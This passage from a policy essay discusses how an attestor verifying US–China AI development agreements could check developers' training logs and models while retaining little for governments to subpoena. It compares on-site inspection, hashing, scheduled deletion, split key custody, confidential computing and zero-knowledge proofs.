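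Signal can deliver messages without reading them, but an attestor has to examine evidence before it can reach a verdict. Even if it uses codenames and silos, as METR does, it still holds that evidence. An attestor that wants as little to hand over under subpoena as Signal has must find ways to examine evidence without keeping it in readable form.

### Inspecting on the developer's premises

The US nonprofit's inspectors could read the Chinese developer's training logs on the developer's own computer in Hangzhou and fly home with only a verdict. If prosecutors in the chip case then subpoenaed the nonprofit, it would have no logs to produce. The inspectors' access has to end when they leave the building, because a court might decide that the nonprofit controls any files they can still open from California.

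The nonprofit would also need a way to show later which logs its inspectors had read. It could use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervised computer that uses this method. The developer loads its training code and records of computing use onto the computer, and its representative makes sure that nobody uses them for anything else. The outside verifier takes away only a hash. Baker and colleagues designed the system so that a developer's employees could check what their company had declared, but an attestor's inspectors could use it too.

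An intelligence agency could still learn something from a hash. If it had stolen a copy of the logs, it could hash the copy to check whether it was genuine. It could also work out a very short record, such as one test score, by hashing every possible score until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

Running model weights usually takes a computing cluster, not a personal computer. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where tests could run without exposing private data. They think this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't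 ready.

### Deleting on a schedule

Some tests take longer than a visit, so the attestor may need to keep copies for a while. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data for a short period, perhaps days, especially if checks find no discrepancies. They also suggest keeping only a random sample, which the verifier would choose from a list of hashes sent by the developer, without seeing the data. Their proposals concern data that a developer stores to prove its own compliance, but an attestor could apply the same limits to its copies.

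American law allows routine deletion but punishes deletion meant to obstruct an investigation. In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron as regulators began investigating, and a jury convicted it. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions hadn't required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. It also said that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy. By then Congress had passed Section 1519 of Title 18, which allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records with intent to impede a federal investigation, even one that hasn't started.

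Once the nonprofit expected a demand for its files, it would have to stop deleting anything relevant, so it should set its deletion schedule before it receives the first file. With a seven-day schedule, prosecutors would get at most a week's files, if no backup survived. But they can, without a judge's approval, tell a cloud host to preserve its copy for 90 days while they seek a warrant.

The Beijing institute can delete less, because China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs would show who had connected to the institute and when, but not what the files contained.

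### Encryption and split custody

With encryption, the attestor can store a file for years without being able to read it. The Chinese developer could encrypt its logs after the inspection, give the attestor the encrypted copy and keep the key in Hangzhou. A US court could order the attestor to hand over its copy, but prosecutors couldn't read it without the key. However, the developer could refuse to unlock the file if a rival disputed the verdict.

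Split custody divides the key among several holders so that neither the developer nor any single holder decides alone. Suppose one holder is in the United States, one in China and one in Switzerland, and the key is the number 7. (A real key can run to 78 digits.) All the sums use remainders after division by 11, so 12 counts as 1 and 22 counts as 0. The developer picks a random number, say 5, and calculates 7 + 5*x* for each holder:

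- **United States (*x* = 1):** 7 + 5 = 12, which counts as 1.
- **China (*x* = 2):** 7 + 10 = 17, which counts as 6.
- **Switzerland (*x* = 3):** 7 + 15 = 22, which counts as 0.

Each holder receives one result, called a share. The formula describes a straight line, so any two shares are enough to find it. The American and Chinese holders can subtract their shares to get the slope, 6 − 1 = 5. They then go back one step from the American share to find the key: 1 − 5 = −4, which counts as 7. The American holder can't do this alone, because a share of 1 fits every possible key from 0 to 10, each with a different slope.

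To require all three holders, the developer could instead choose three random-looking numbers that add up to the key, such as 3, 9 and 6. They total 18, which counts as 7. Any two holders together would still know nothing about the key, because the missing number could be anything.

| Who has the shares | Any two of three needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| US government alone | Can't get the key | Can't get the key |
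| Chinese government alone | Can't get the key | Can't get the key |
| Swiss government alone | Can't get the key | Can't get the key |
| Any two of these governments together | Can get the key | Can't get the key |
| Everyone except one holder, who refuses or has lost the share | Can open the file | Can't open the file |

The table assumes that only one government can reach each holder. If the Swiss holder stored its share with Google, US authorities could collect two shares and get the key. A US court might also find that the American holder controlled both shares if the holders' contract entitled it to the Swiss share on request. The contract should therefore let every holder refuse another holder's request for its share.

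Under the two-of-three rule, each developer also has to trust the third state not to help the rival's government. Requiring all three shares removes that danger but gives every holder a veto. If the American developer accused its Chinese rival of cheating, Beijing could protect the rival by ordering the Chinese holder to refuse.

A holder can also block access by accident. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, required all three of its trustees to help decrypt the votes in its 2025 election. One trustee lost a private key, so nobody could recover the result, according to the association's notice, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025). Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee as the cryptographer Moti Yung. The association held a new election and decided to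 require only two of the three keys in future, which heise online's *WTF* describes as slightly weaker security. An attestor couldn't recover in the same way if the locked file held the only evidence from last year's inspection, because that inspection can't be repeated.

Requiring two of the three key holders to reopen a file is probably the better rule for a disputed verdict. Each developer's file should have its own key, so that handing over one key doesn't expose every file, which was the problem Lavabit faced. The holders also have to choose carefully where they reopen a file, because officers who entered the room could take the decrypted logs.

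### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing is meant to let an attestor test material that neither it nor the computer's operator can read. The processor encrypts its memory with keys the operator never has. It also signs a record of the software it has loaded, which a developer can check before sending any data. The developer would then supply its model, the attestor would supply its test, and the machine would release only the score.

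This protection no longer slows computers down much. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4–8% when running language models on Nvidia's H100 chips. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a slowdown of about 1–3% with well-configured software, and 10–13% for training on eight chips. Poor configurations caused slowdowns of 30–40%. They work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the security works.

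The security is weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device fitted between the memory and its slot to record encrypted data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the same data at the same address identically each time, which lets an attacker work out secrets from the patterns. Fixing this would require new hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) acknowledged the attack but offered no fix, because the company doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position.

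*TEE Anchor* adds that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack because the attacker needs physical access to them. That helps against thieves, but a state can send officers into a data centre on its own territory and order the guards to let them in. American officers couldn't reach a machine in the Chinese developer's own building, but the developer might tamper with it to fake a pass.

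*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that users also have to trust the chip maker. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied. A Chinese developer might therefore refuse to put its weights in a sealed machine with American chips, whatever the attestor promised.

Related hardware for checking AI work is at the pilot stage. Amodo describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The pilot checks computations by rerunning them on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a separate H100 testbed, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. Baker and colleagues expect developers to be able to evade hardware-based checks until research makes substantial progress.

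### Proofs that reveal only the checked fact

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The developer first commits to its weights by giving the attestor a value that works much like a hash. It then runs an agreed test and produces a proof that the committed model got the stated score. The attestor can check the proof in seconds without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. If officials demanded the attestor's file, they would get the commitment, the proof and the score.

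Proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments) takes nearly 15 minutes. Proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

Newer systems are much faster. Xia and colleagues also list Attestable, a commercial system that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. That is about 20 times as fast per token as the 13-billion-parameter example, although the hardware and security settings differ. China's draft export controls start at 2 trillion parameters, about 65 times the size of the model Attestable used.

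Checking a limit on training requires a different kind of proof. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chooses, which avoids proving every training step. Each 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds to prove for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof could confirm how well a model performs, but not how much computing power the developer used to train it or whether the chips were smuggled.

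Some faster methods reveal part of the secret. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof that took 388 seconds with a method that takes milliseconds. But the faster proof includes some of the model's weights, so an attestor that ran many such checks would gradually collect more of them, and officials could demand that it hand them over.

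Interest in these methods extends beyond the United States. Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data, but accepts that verifiable safety is at an early stage. The main limit for an attestor is that a proof needs a precisely defined claim. "This model scored below 20% on this test" is precise enough, but "this model is safe" is not, so inspectors will still have to judge such claims themselves.

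### What officials could still obtain

Inspectors remember what they read, and a grand jury can order them to testify about it. An inspector might be able to explain a valuable training method in one sentence, though nobody could memorise a model's weights or months of training logs. In the chip case, prosecutors could ask which chips appeared in the logs. Automated tests reduce this danger because fewer people need to see the evidence.

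A single yes-or-no verdict reveals little to a rival, but verdicts on 20 well-chosen questions can identify one number among a million. If the American developer could keep asking whether its rival's training run had exceeded different thresholds, it would soon know the size of the run. The developers should therefore agree on the questions and dates in advance.

A government can also try to make an attestor change its design. In 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI wanted to open an iPhone that one of them had used. On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help. The Intercept's *Apple slams order to hack a killer's iPhone, inflaming encryption debate* (2016) reports that the order was to write a new version of the phone's operating system, not to break its encryption. According to Apple's *A Message to Our Customers*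 (2016), this software would have removed security features so that the FBI could rapidly try possible passcodes.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" (Lowell Milken Institute, *All Writs Act Handout*, 2016). Apple warned that the same argument could let officials order it to build surveillance software. The dispute never reached an appeals court because the FBI got into the phone with outside help in March and dropped its demand. In February, a judge in Brooklyn had refused to issue a similar order in another case.

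It is therefore unclear whether a US court could order the nonprofit to save the Chinese developer's logs at the next inspection, or to alter its testing software to secretly keep a copy. In an intelligence case, officials might also cite FISA's duties to assist. Chinese officers could give the Beijing institute similar instructions without going to court. A developer can partly protect itself by checking the attestor's software before each inspection and refusing to load data if the software has changed.

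Each government can demand secrets directly from its own country's developer, however little an attestor holds. The additional secrets it could get through an attestor are mainly the foreign developer's test results, training logs and security findings. Each attestor also creates new material, such as notes comparing the two companies. A government can also use an attestor to get the domestic developer's secrets more quietly, because the developer might never learn about the demand.

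The nonprofit could therefore keep a fuller file on the American developer than on the Chinese one without greatly extending either government's reach. But the American developer might object that the nonprofit was keeping less evidence about its rival.

### Defending a verdict with less evidence

Suppose the nonprofit passes the Chinese developer, then deletes the logs it checked and keeps only the verdict. A year later, the American developer claims that its rival had trained beyond the agreed limit. The nonprofit can't show that its verdict was right. It could have rechecked the logs if it had kept them, but prosecutors could also have demanded them.

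Where a zero-knowledge proof is practical, it avoids this trade-off, because the attestor can keep the proof and anyone can check it again. For other evidence, the best compromise is probably for the developer to keep the logs and the attestor to keep a hash of them. In a dispute, the developer would produce the logs, and inspectors would compare them with the hash and repeat the test. The agreement should count missing logs as a fail. Storage costs would not justify losing them, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data an AI model processes adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

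A matching hash shows that the logs haven't changed since the inspection, but not that they were accurate. Inspectors would still have to compare them with other evidence, such as chip counts and energy use, during the inspection.

| Method | What a demand to the attestor would yield | Can the attestor recheck its verdict? | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the premises | Verdict, hash and inspectors' memories | If the developer kept the logs | Usable now |
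| Scheduled deletion | Files not yet deleted | Until deletion | Usable now |
| Key held by the developer | An encrypted copy | If the developer unlocks it | Usable now |
| Two-of-three custody | An encrypted copy, and a share if the attestor holds one | If two holders agree | Usable now |
| Sealed hardware | Score and software record | If the developer supplies the model again | Fast, but open to physical attack |
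| Zero-knowledge proof | Commitment, proof and score | Yes | Practical for smaller models and precise claims |

Leaving the logs with the developer also means that China could forbid the developer to produce them, for example under its export controls. Two-of-three custody would solve this, since the American and Swiss holders could open the file without Chinese consent. But American prosecutors in the chip case could get the file opened the same way if Switzerland agreed to help them.
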